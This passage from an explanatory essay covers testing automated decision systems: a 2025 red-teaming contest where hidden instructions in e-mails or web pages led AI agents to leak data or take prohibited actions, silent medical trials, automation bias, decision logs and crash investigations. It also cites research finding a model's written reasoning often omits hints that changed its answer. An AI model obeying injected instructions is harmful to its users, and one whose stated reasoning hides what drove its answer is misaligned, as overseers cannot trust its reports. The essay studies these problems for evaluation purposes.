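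Similar weaknesses keep appearing. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* was already stressing basic security "again". In Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, the consultant Carl Hunt notes that many of the problems in the 2025 findings have lasted for years. Each report pools the results of several firms, so the repetition suggests that lessons spread slowly but does not prove that any one firm ignored its results. The Bank of England advises firms to check that a repair has been installed, that it works and that it has reduced their exposure.

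### The 2025 competition against AI agents

Public competitions are less realistic than tests on a live system, but they involve many more attackers. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 language models, on a platform run by the company Gray Swan AI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports roughly 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

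The organisers wrote 44 scenarios in fields such as finance, healthcare and customer support. For each one, they gave an agent simulated tools and rules, and defined in advance what would count as a breach, such as disclosing another patient's records. Attackers competed for $171,800 in prizes. They did not know which model they faced, but they saw its response immediately and could adjust their next attempt.

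An automated judge scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to experts at the UK and US government AI institutes. Participants had good reason to appeal when an attack was wrongly rejected, but none to report one that was wrongly accepted, so scoring errors in their favour probably went uncorrected more often.

In a direct attack, the attacker talks to the agent as its user. In an indirect attack, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads while doing its job, such as an e-mail, a web page or a log file.

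| Type of breach | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | – |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The 36.8% figure is the most worrying for automated decision systems, because an agent that trades on news or sorts incoming messages has to read text written by strangers. Like the results of other adversarial tests, it does not measure how often systems fail in normal use. Newer models have since replaced those in the contest. The scenarios also had no human operators, who might have noticed something wrong or been fooled too.

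The contest's overall attack success rate was 12.7%, but the organisers counted successes per user session, and a session could include several attempts. Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4%. Both calculations are valid, but a developer could make the same agents look almost four times as safe by choosing the lower figure.

### What people find, and what they miss

Several of the 2025 CBEST findings would be hard to discover by varying a program's inputs. Some helpdesks barely checked callers' identities, so attackers using fraudulently obtained credentials could gain further access. Some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some fell for deceptive e-mails. Job descriptions and social media revealed details useful to attackers. An intruder could combine these weaknesses, which lie outside the trading algorithm, to reach the settings that control it.

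People can also bring knowledge that an automated attacker lacks. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares teams on three challenges. On the hardest and most realistic, a team of people working with AI solved the whole first part and got much further than any AI-only team. The comparison is not entirely fair because some AI agents lacked the administrator rights needed for certain tools. AI has also improved quickly since then, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July showed. The technical advantage of human attackers may not last, but testers will still need people to study how staff treat a colleague at the door or a manager on the telephone.

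Human attackers cover a system unevenly. They try what they know and tend to follow a promising route, so an untouched part of the system may be safe or merely uninteresting. One way to estimate what they missed is to have two teams work separately and compare their findings:

*N* ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

Here *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of weaknesses each team found, *m* is the number both found and *N* is the estimated total. If one team finds 12, the other finds 10 and six weaknesses are on both lists, the estimate is 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four are still to be found. The formula assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious ones, so the true number left is probably higher.

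Exercises are also hard to repeat. Operators who have been fooled once will be more suspicious the next time, and attackers improve with practice, so a difference in results between two exercises may reflect the people rather than the system. For example, the organisers of the 2025 competition warn that adding OpenAI's o3 late in the contest may have raised attackers' success rate against it.

### Why a failed attack proves little

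A single successful attack proves that the tested version has a weakness under the test conditions, provided that the attackers followed the rules and the scoring was correct. An attack may fail because the system is strong, or because the attackers ran out of time, lacked a skill or looked for weaknesses in the wrong place.

How much reassurance a failure gives depends on how likely the team was to find a weakness if there was one. Call that probability *d*, and let *p* be the probability, before the exercise, that the system has a serious weakness. If the team finds nothing, the probability becomes

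*p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*)

Suppose *p*, the probability that the system has a particular weakness, is 50% before the exercise, and two teams hand in identical reports saying they found nothing. If the first team would find the weakness 95% of the time when it exists, its report lowers the probability to about 5%. If the second team would find it only 20% of the time, its report lowers the probability to 44%, which is hardly worth the cost of the exercise.

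Organisers seldom know *d*, but they can estimate it by planting weaknesses in a test copy and counting how many the team finds. The estimate will be too high if the planted weaknesses are easier to find than the real ones. In the 2025 competition, about 97% of attempts failed, yet attackers repeatedly breached all 22 models, in every category the organisers tested.

### The dispute over standards

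Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming of AI has become too narrow. The field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of an exercise, so two companies can both say they have red-teamed a product after doing very different amounts of work. Most exercises examine a finished model, but many failures arise from how people and other software use it. They also warn that an exercise is only for show if there is no process for acting on its findings.

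Interviews with practitioners support part of this criticism. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of attacks for testing language models. They found that practitioners overlooked who would be using a system, in what setting and over how long a conversation, because of how they thought about risk. Neither paper measures how many exercises are mainly for show, so that charge is a reasonable warning but not an established fact about the industry.

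The financial tests address some of these objections because they have written rules and include staff and procedures. Other fields are less advanced. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, recommends establishing adversarial testing of military software in 2026 and 2027. The recommendation suggests that such testing is not yet routine, although armed forces may run exercises they do not publish.

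Independent testers can help, because a company's own staff may share its blind spots or hesitate to embarrass a colleague. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires firms that use internal testers to bring in external ones for every third test, and the company that supplies the threat intelligence must always be external. However, outsiders need time to learn how the system works.

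Another remedy is to set thresholds before the exercise, as the fictional ambulance service did. A company that decides afterwards what counts as serious can explain away almost any result. But the ECB has a good reason to avoid a pass mark, because a firm that could fail would be tempted to choose a narrow scope or weak attackers, and would learn less. Thresholds seem most useful for deciding whether to release a system and least useful for training the defenders.

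After an exercise finds a type of failure, developers can also run a larger test with a fixed method to measure how often it occurs. For the ambulance service, they could run the ranking software on thousands of simulated storms with different numbers of vague calls.

Finally, developers can turn each finding into a regression test and rerun it whenever the system changes. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends storing adversarial inputs for this purpose. Rerunning the tests is particularly important when a product relies on another company's language model, because an update to that model can change the product's behaviour even if the product's own code stays the same.

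The organisers of the 2025 competition kept 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per target behaviour, the attacks worked on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attempts the success rate approached 100% for most models. A regression test that tries each attack once could therefore pass a system that a persistent attacker would soon defeat.

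The organisers planned to keep their leaderboard private so that developers would not tune their models to the known attacks. But even a private collection contains only attacks that someone has already found. Regression tests are good at catching old faults that return, but, as with KataGo, developers need new attackers to find similar faults.

Some findings cannot become automatic tests. The ambulance service can replay the false calls to each new version of its software and check that real patients keep their place in the queue. But it has to run another exercise with people to find out whether dispatchers still make the call-backs. Staff turnover or a new shift pattern can bring the weakness back even if the code has not changed.

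## Silent trials and tests with the people who use the system

In a silent trial, or shadow mode, developers run the system on current patients, calls or traffic but keep its output hidden, so a wrong answer cannot do harm. Because nobody acts on the output, developers need separate tests to find out how people would respond to it.

### How a silent trial works

The developers first freeze the system so that all the results come from one version. They connect it to the live feeds it would use in service and let it run at normal speed. For each case, they store the output, the time it appeared and the version that produced it, without showing them to the operators.

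Researchers running a silent trial also need to store the cases in which the system produced nothing. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that three medical institutions used for a silent trial of an AI model that reads microscope slides. The software records both failed and successful runs, so researchers can measure how many eligible cases the trial captured and how long each result took. Leaving out the failures would make the model look better than it is, because its accuracy would be calculated only from the cases it processed.

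Next, the developers compare the stored outputs with what happened. The wait depends on the setting. A near miss on the road is over in seconds, but a registry may take weeks to confirm a cardiac arrest. The person who determines the ground truth should not see the system's output, because it could sway their judgement in doubtful cases. The trial plan should also cover what researchers do if they notice a hidden alert that could save someone. The simplest way to avoid that dilemma is to leave the outputs unread until the case is over.

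Finally, the developers decide whether the system can move to the next stage, using a rule they should write before the trial starts. For emergency-call software, the rule might set a minimum share of calls analysed and of cardiac arrests detected, and a maximum delay and number of false alerts per shift. If they change the software to meet the rule, they need to test it again on new cases.

### What live data add to replay

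Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case that needs surgery a higher score than a randomly chosen case that does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's AUC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original collection, but 0.50 in a silent trial with 150 new patients in 2020, where it flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

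The new patients were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, so the researchers first added age and kidney side to the model. The AUC rose only to 0.51. The main cause of the low AUC was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, which still differed after the same processing. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.84 with no change to the model. The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 202 patients, in which the AUC was 0.92. Replaying the original images could not have exposed the fault, because they were all JPEGs.

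Stored records can also make data look more available than they were. A patient's file may contain a blood test result that arrived after the decision. Campanella and colleagues list this among the problems that retrospective studies miss. Such studies also miss delays. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an AI tool that checks clinicians' decisions during visits to clinics run by the company Penda. Observers who followed clinicians at work found that slow computer systems often kept the tool from responding in near-real time, which earlier testing had not shown.

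A silent trial works best for software that gives warnings, since a hidden warning doesn't change the data the software receives next. It works less well for software that brakes a car or trades shares because, as in an open-loop replay, the software's decisions don't affect what happens next.

Silent trials are also often too short to catch rare failures. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent deployment covering 1,052 admissions. A fault that affects one admission in 10,000 would have had about a 10% chance of appearing.

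### The Copenhagen emergency calls

On recordings from 2014, the Copenhagen software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, and it raised no false alarm in 97.3% of the calls without one. Blomberg and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to test whether the software helped dispatchers. From September 2018 to December 2019, whenever the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest in an eligible call, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Of the 5,242 calls randomised this way, 654 were confirmed cardiac arrests that met the conditions for the main analysis.

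| | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 336 | 318 |
| Average time until the software's alert | 80 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised the arrest | 102 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 304 (90.5%) | 296 (93.1%) |
| Calls in which the dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 208 (61.9%) | 206 (64.8%) |

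The group with hidden alerts was in effect a silent trial, and its results alone would have looked very promising. The software flagged arrests 22 seconds before dispatchers recognised them, and it flagged all 32 arrests that dispatchers missed. But when dispatchers could see the alerts, they were no faster and still missed 22 arrests.

The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. The difference in recognition, calculated from the counts in the table, is 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.6 to +6.8. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 points, the software's lead in the earlier study. But they enrolled only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those arrests without help, so the gain could not have exceeded 9.5 points even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert.

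One likely reason dispatchers ignored alerts is that most were false. Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were for confirmed arrests, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Obeying every alert would have caught 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. An ambulance service might accept that, since it would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7%, but individual dispatchers would still see mostly false alerts.

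*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software also gave no reasons for its alerts. A dispatcher therefore could not check what had triggered one. Blomberg and colleagues thought they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also note that the same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so they may have learned from the visible alerts and improved on the calls where alerts were hidden, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The trial cannot separate these explanations because it did not vary the training, the false-alert rate or the display.

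The randomised trial did expose a shortage of server capacity, a fault unrelated to the dispatchers. Because of it, the software analysed only about 75% of the emergency calls received during the trial, and its detection rate of 85.0% applies only to those calls. The downtime affected cardiac arrests and other calls equally, so the software probably flagged only about 64% of all arrests, whereas dispatchers recognised 77.5% on their own. A short silent trial that required the software to analyse a minimum share of calls would have revealed the shortage before the randomised trial began.

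A more recent review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025), reports that up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital still go unrecognised in the first emergency call. It describes such software as clearly promising and cites the retrospective Copenhagen study, which did not test how dispatchers respond to alerts.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Epic, a US company that makes electronic health records, released software to predict sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the software on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s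 widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

Part of the gap arose because Epic used billing codes as the ground truth for sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called this imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, given its definition.

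*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) summarises the earlier results for admitted patients, in which the software flagged 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. At these rates, in 1,000 hospital stays with 70 cases of sepsis, the software would flag 23 of the cases and miss 47. It would also flag about 170 patients without sepsis, so staff would receive alerts for roughly one patient in five.

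In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The health systems displayed the new version's alerts and ran the old version silently for comparison.

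| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, but staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. It is also unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the definition of sepsis before then, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. A hospital that relied on the published AUC would overlook these patients.

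The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could produce far too many alerts or far too few. This supports the case for local evaluation in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025). By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

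Wong and colleagues would ideally have tested both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. Visible alerts can distort the results because the study counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts both orders can therefore help create the diagnosis that makes it count as correct. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, which is reassuring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a successful system can also seem to get worse, because staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted. For a system with no predecessor in use, a silent trial may be the last chance to measure accuracy without either effect.

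### Few evaluations include the users

Silent trials are becoming more common in medicine. Campanella and colleagues cite a recent review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. El Arab and colleagues searched for all kinds of evaluation done after a model's development and found only 18 eligible studies, a few of which used silent or staged testing. They also cite a 2026 review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and others, which found inconsistent terms and reporting and no formal guidance.

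These totals don't show how many trials also examined human factors, meaning how people understand and use a system. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, a review of a neighbouring field, suggests that the share may be low. It covers six clinical evaluations, which were not specifically silent trials. Two assessed how far people agreed with the software and how usable it was. None reported whether wrong recommendations, malfunctions or user mistakes had caused errors.

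A silent trial can include some of this work if researchers study the users separately. Kwong and colleagues found that people without training took under a minute on average to get a prediction, and they asked patients' families what they thought of the tool. But the researchers could not observe whether the tool would change a surgeon's decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* therefore recommends a small study of usability, overrides and automation bias after the silent trial and before a randomised one. Before researchers in Copenhagen spent 16 months on their main trial, such a study might have shown that dispatchers were ignoring alerts.

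### Automation bias and short handover times

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's advice over other evidence, even when the other evidence is right. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning.

The Copenhagen dispatchers mostly had the opposite problem, ignoring correct alerts. But the trial could not detect errors of omission, because it excluded every call in which the software gave no alert. The software missed 15% of the cardiac arrests in the calls it analysed. If dispatchers came to trust it, they might recognise such arrests later than they would without it.

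Experiments in aviation have found both kinds of error. In one, every pilot who received a false automated warning to shut down an engine did so, although they had said in interviews that they would only reduce its power. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When it failed near the end of the session, far fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they worked without it. Experience does not reliably prevent these errors, and people tend to become less watchful when a device has worked well for a long time.

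Time pressure makes matters worse because checking advice takes time. Suppose an automated car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) fails to detect a stopped lorry that comes into view 120 metres ahead. Braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 42 metres to stop. The driver has (120 − 42) / 25, or about 3.1 seconds, to notice that the car is not slowing, decide that it should be, and start braking.

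### Measuring override in a simulator

Researchers can count overrides in live use, and *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists them among the evidence to collect. A low override rate may mean that the advice is good or that people have stopped checking it. In simulator studies, researchers can distinguish between these explanations by deliberately planting faults or wrong advice, known as seeded errors.

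In a made-up experiment with the lorry as the seeded error, forty drivers each spend an hour in a simulator in which the automated car works perfectly, then meet the lorry. Of these, 22 brake within the 3.1-second deadline, 12 brake too late and six never brake. The 34 who braked could well average 2.8 seconds, which is within the deadline, yet 18 of the 40 drivers would have crashed. Researchers should therefore report the share who overrode the system before the deadline, and count those who never did.

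The other main measure is the share of wrong advice that people follow. Some would have made the same mistake anyway, so researchers need a comparison group that gets no advice. Imagine that operators decide correctly in 80% of cases without advice, 95% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Wrong advice has raised their error rate from 20% to 50%, so 30 points of it are due to the advice. If the system is right in a fraction *a* of cases, the operators' overall accuracy with advice is

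0.95 × *a* + 0.50 × (1 − *a*)

This exceeds 80% only if the system is right in more than two-thirds of cases. If the system is right in 95% of cases, the operators would be right in about 93%, so it would help overall despite the bias. However, the system may be wrong mainly in the cases where a mistake does the most harm, and the average would not show this. El Arab and colleagues describe a similarly mixed result from a 2026 experiment by Wang and others on reading brain scans. AI help improved the readers' average performance but also led them to change some decisions wrongly.

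The rate at which researchers seed errors affects the result in two ways. If half the advice in the imaginary experiment were wrong, the operators' accuracy would be 72.5%, and a system that helps in normal use would seem harmful. Reweighting the results to the real error rate, as in importance sampling, corrects this. But frequent wrong advice also soon makes people suspicious, and reweighting does not correct for that change in behaviour. In normal use, where wrong advice is rare, they might follow it more than 50% of the time.

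A better design gives each person a long run of correct advice followed by one or two errors, as in the air-traffic study. This requires many more participants, since each provides only one or two useful observations. Volunteers who know they are in an experiment may still be more alert than a tired operator on a night shift, so a poor result is more informative than a good one. If 18 of 40 alert volunteers cannot stop for the lorry, the developers should not count the driver as a safeguard in that situation, and the car has to detect the lorry and brake by itself.

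## Whether logs and decision records allow a later review

After a crash, investigators need to know whether the software detected the danger too late, chose the wrong response, or gave a warning that the driver ignored. The damage to the car looks the same in each case, so they can tell the cases apart only if the system stored a *decision record*, which holds the inputs, software version, settings, timing, output and human response for one decision. Developers rely on the same records for replays and silent trials, so gaps in them also weaken testing.

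### What a record needs to contain

If an automated car failed to detect a stopped lorry on a real road, as in the simulator experiment, an outside reviewer who could not talk to the developers would need these items to work out why.

| Item | Contents | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera, radar and map data as the software received them, timed by one clock | Could the sensors see the lorry? |
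| Starting state | Objects the software was already tracking, its route and its mode | Did it notice the lorry and then lose it? |
| Version and settings | Exact code, trained model and thresholds | Which system made the decision? |
| Timing | When data arrived, when the computation ended, when the brakes responded | Did the right decision come too late? |
| Output | The decision and its score | How close did the car come to braking? |
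| Human response | What the display showed, and when the driver steered or braked | Did the driver have a fair chance? |
| Outcome | What happened next, and how reviewers judged it | Was the decision wrong? |

Salako and Muhammad propose a similar record for the monitor that allows or stops a car's planned movement. For each decision, they would store the software version, labels for the driving conditions, and a synchronised trace of the inputs. They count one decision each time the monitor runs, not each time a sensor delivers data. If a camera supplies three frames per decision, counting frames would make the failure rate look three times lower than it is.

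They accept that storing all this may not always be feasible, but cite a large US field trial of connected cars that came close. The trial recorded vehicle and sensor data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts later added details such as the weather and the shape of the road.

A log can easily record the wrong software version. Knight Capital planned to install new code on eight servers, but one of them didn't get it, so a log that copied the version number from the plan would have been wrong for that server. It is safer for each machine to store a fingerprint with every decision. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the files the machine is running, and it changes if any of those files change.

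### What defeats a reconstruction

A record that starts too late can be useless even if it contains the right kinds of data. Suppose a car brakes only after it detects an obstacle in three consecutive frames. If the record begins with the third frame, the software will detect the obstacle only once and will not brake when a reviewer replays the record.

Logs can show events in the wrong order if their clocks are not synchronised. In the Copenhagen trial, the hidden alerts came 80 seconds into the call on average, and dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest at 102 seconds. If the clock that timed the dispatchers had been 30 seconds slow, the log would have put recognition at 72 seconds, and the software would have appeared slower than the dispatchers.

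Some software can give different answers to the same input. It may draw random numbers, or run on processors that add many small values in a varying order, which changes the rounded total slightly. The difference is usually harmless, but if a car brakes at a score of 0.5, scores of 0.50001 in one run and 0.49999 in the next lead to opposite decisions. Storing the random seeds and intermediate results solves most of this problem. Without them, a reviewer can run the software many times. If the recorded decision appears in 30 of 100 runs, the record is consistent with the software, but another outcome was more likely.

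Storage limits can bias the log. A car whose sensors produce 1 gigabyte a second would fill a 4-terabyte disk in about 67 minutes, so such systems tend to overwrite the oldest data and save a clip only when something triggers it, such as hard braking. If the main trigger is the software's own alert, the log will contain all the false alarms but few of the dangers the software missed. The company would then see mostly false alarms and might wrongly make the software less sensitive. It can reduce this bias by adding triggers that do not depend on the software, such as sudden steering by the driver, and by saving a small random sample of ordinary decisions.

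Some systems store an explanation of each decision, such as a list of the most important inputs or a paragraph written by a language model. The explanation may not match the computation that produced the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions given to the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. When a hint changed the model's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

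A reviewer can test an explanation by changing the input it names and running the software again. If the explanation is that a car braked for a pedestrian, the software should no longer brake when the pedestrian is removed from the data. This test requires the original inputs and software version, so a stored explanation cannot replace them.

### Rehearsing a reconstruction

Developers can look for these gaps before deployment by picking a decision at random and asking an outsider to reconstruct it from the record alone. A silent trial is a good time to do this, because the system is running on live data and a gap in the log has not yet harmed anyone.

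The outsider gets the record and the written manuals but may not question the developers. They use these to write down which version ran, what it received, what it decided, how the operator responded and when each event happened. They then load that version, feed it the stored inputs and check whether it produces the stored output. The developers should decide in advance what counts as a match. For a brake command, a match might be the same decision within 50 milliseconds.

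Suppose the fictional ambulance service tries this on a call that its software ranked fourth at 9:14 p.m. The record holds the caller's details, the software version and an urgency score of 0.71. The outsider can reproduce the score but not the rank, because the rank depended on the other calls in the queue, which nobody stored. The service can fix this in an afternoon by storing the queue with each decision, but if it had discovered the gap after a patient died waiting, no one could have recovered the missing calls.

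One decision is too small a sample to show whether the records are usable. If one record in ten is unusable, a single randomly chosen record will probably be usable, but a random sample of 30 will include at least one unusable record about 96% of the time. The sample should be drawn from all decisions, including those in which the system did nothing.

Most randomly chosen decisions will be routine, but serious incidents often involve overloads, restarts and loss of power, which can also damage the record. Developers should therefore cut the power during a few decisions, or flood the system with messages, and ask the outsider to reconstruct those decisions too. It is also worth leaving some records unopened until just before the company's deletion date, to check that they still exist and that someone can still run the old software.

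### Two false alarms and two misses

Even when an outsider can rebuild a decision, someone has to judge whether it was right. Salako and Muhammad specify beforehand that the monitor should intervene only if the car's planned movement would break a stated safety condition. If the monitor allowed the movement, later sensor data can show whether that was right. If it intervened, reviewers need a counterfactual replay of what would have happened otherwise. Each verdict is marked as observed or reconstructed, so later readers know which ones depend on a model.

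Salako and Muhammad illustrate this with an invented log. Three of its entries come from almost identical situations.

| Car's speed | Distance to object | Closing speed | Monitor's decision | Correct decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.9 m/s | 23.1 m | 7.5 m/s | Intervene | Intervene (reconstructed) | Correct |
| 14.8 m/s | 22.4 m | 7.3 m/s | Intervene | Allow (reconstructed) | False alarm |
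| 14.5 m/s | 20.9 m | 7.3 m/s | Allow | Intervene (observed) | Miss |

The object was nearer in the second case than in the first, but only the first required an intervention. Something other than these three measurements must have made the difference, perhaps the object's direction or the car's planned path. A company that stored only speeds and distances to save space could not explain any of these results.

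The complete example has 50,000 decisions made under one set of conditions, such as city junctions on dry days with one version of the software. Reviewers find two false alarms, two misses and 49,996 correct decisions. With so few failures, the reviewers need to be extremely accurate. If they misjudge one decision in 10,000, they will get about five wrong, more than the four real failures. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their analysis does not account for doubtful verdicts.

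Now suppose the log records four failures but not their types. The monitor's accuracy is still 99.992%, but the failures could range from four unnecessary interventions to four occasions when it let the car continue into danger. Salako and Muhammad prove that when the log omits the type of failure, even conservative Bayesian inference can give too optimistic an answer. This method combines test results with the assessor's earlier beliefs and reports the lowest confidence those beliefs allow.

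In a simplified example, an assessor is 90% sure that a monitor is good. A good monitor fails once in a million decisions, and only one in 1,000 of those failures is a false alarm. A bad monitor fails once in 10,000 decisions, and half its failures are false alarms. The monitor then makes 50,000 decisions and fails once.

| What the log shows | Probability that the monitor is good |
|---|---|
| One failure, type unknown | 93% |
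| One miss | 96% |
| One false alarm | 2% |

A false alarm is strong evidence that the monitor is bad, because a good monitor almost never produces one. The 93% is an average of the other two figures, weighted towards the miss because the assessor thought a miss was more likely. If the failure was a false alarm, an assessor without that detail will trust a monitor that is almost certainly bad.

Salako and Muhammad work with much stricter targets. Their assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions, and needs to be 95% confident of a given limit on its failure rate. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. The number of further correct decisions needed to restore the assessor's confidence depends on the log and on what the assessor can justify believing.

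| Failure type in the log | What the assessor can justify beforehand | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A minimum failure rate, overall or for each type | About 10 billion |
| Recorded | A minimum rate for each type of failure | About 10 trillion |
| Recorded | A minimum rate for all failures together | No number is enough |

A fleet of 10,000 cars, each making ten decisions a second around the clock, takes a little over a day to make 10 billion decisions and more than three years to make 10 trillion. The last row is so severe because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one type of error, so a single error of that type removes all confidence that the monitor is good.

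These are worst cases for a very sceptical assessor, and Salako and Muhammad chose the targets as illustrations rather than deriving them from crash rates. An assessor with good evidence about how often each type of failure occurs would see a smaller gap. The missing detail also makes no difference if the log contains no failures. If it does contain failures, the assessor can calculate the confidence for each possible combination of types and report the lowest, which takes five calculations for the four failures in 50,000 decisions. Recording the type of each failure when it is logged would be much simpler.

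### Three crash investigations

The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on an Uber crash shows how much investigators can learn from a detailed record. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators could use the record to trace what the software did almost moment by moment.

| Time before impact | What the software or operator did |
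|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 seconds | The laser scanner detects her and the software classifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 seconds | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | It detects an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around it |
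| 1.2 seconds | It detects a bicycle fully in the car's path and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ends, the car starts to slow and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The record shows that the car detected the pedestrian in good time, although video alone would suggest that it never did. It also exposes two faults in the design. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the history of her movements, so it could not predict that she would keep crossing. Uber had also added a one-second delay to prevent hard braking in response to false alarms. The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the delay began, 1.2 seconds before impact, and hit her at 39 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second squared for those 1.2 seconds would have slowed it to about 24 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

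The record was also detailed enough for Uber to run a later version of its software on the same sensor data. Uber told investigators that this version detected Herzberg 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, but the company did the simulation itself. The car was also a development vehicle with far more recording equipment than an ordinary car, so investigators can't usually expect such a detailed record.

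Cruise had a good record of a crash involving one of its driverless taxis but did not fully disclose it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the taxi's path. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers later established from the taxi's data that it had misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore pulled over instead of staying where it was.

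Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, the staff planned to let officials see it on video, but connection problems disrupted playback in some meetings and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's early written reports to the federal road-safety agency also left it out. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, and a further $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of submitting a false report. If the regulator had been able to download the record directly, it would not have depended on a video call or on what Cruise chose to write.

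In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties disputed whether the car's crash data still existed. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family wanted the "collision snapshot", a package of video and other data that the car had saved around the crash. Tesla said for years that it could not find the snapshot.

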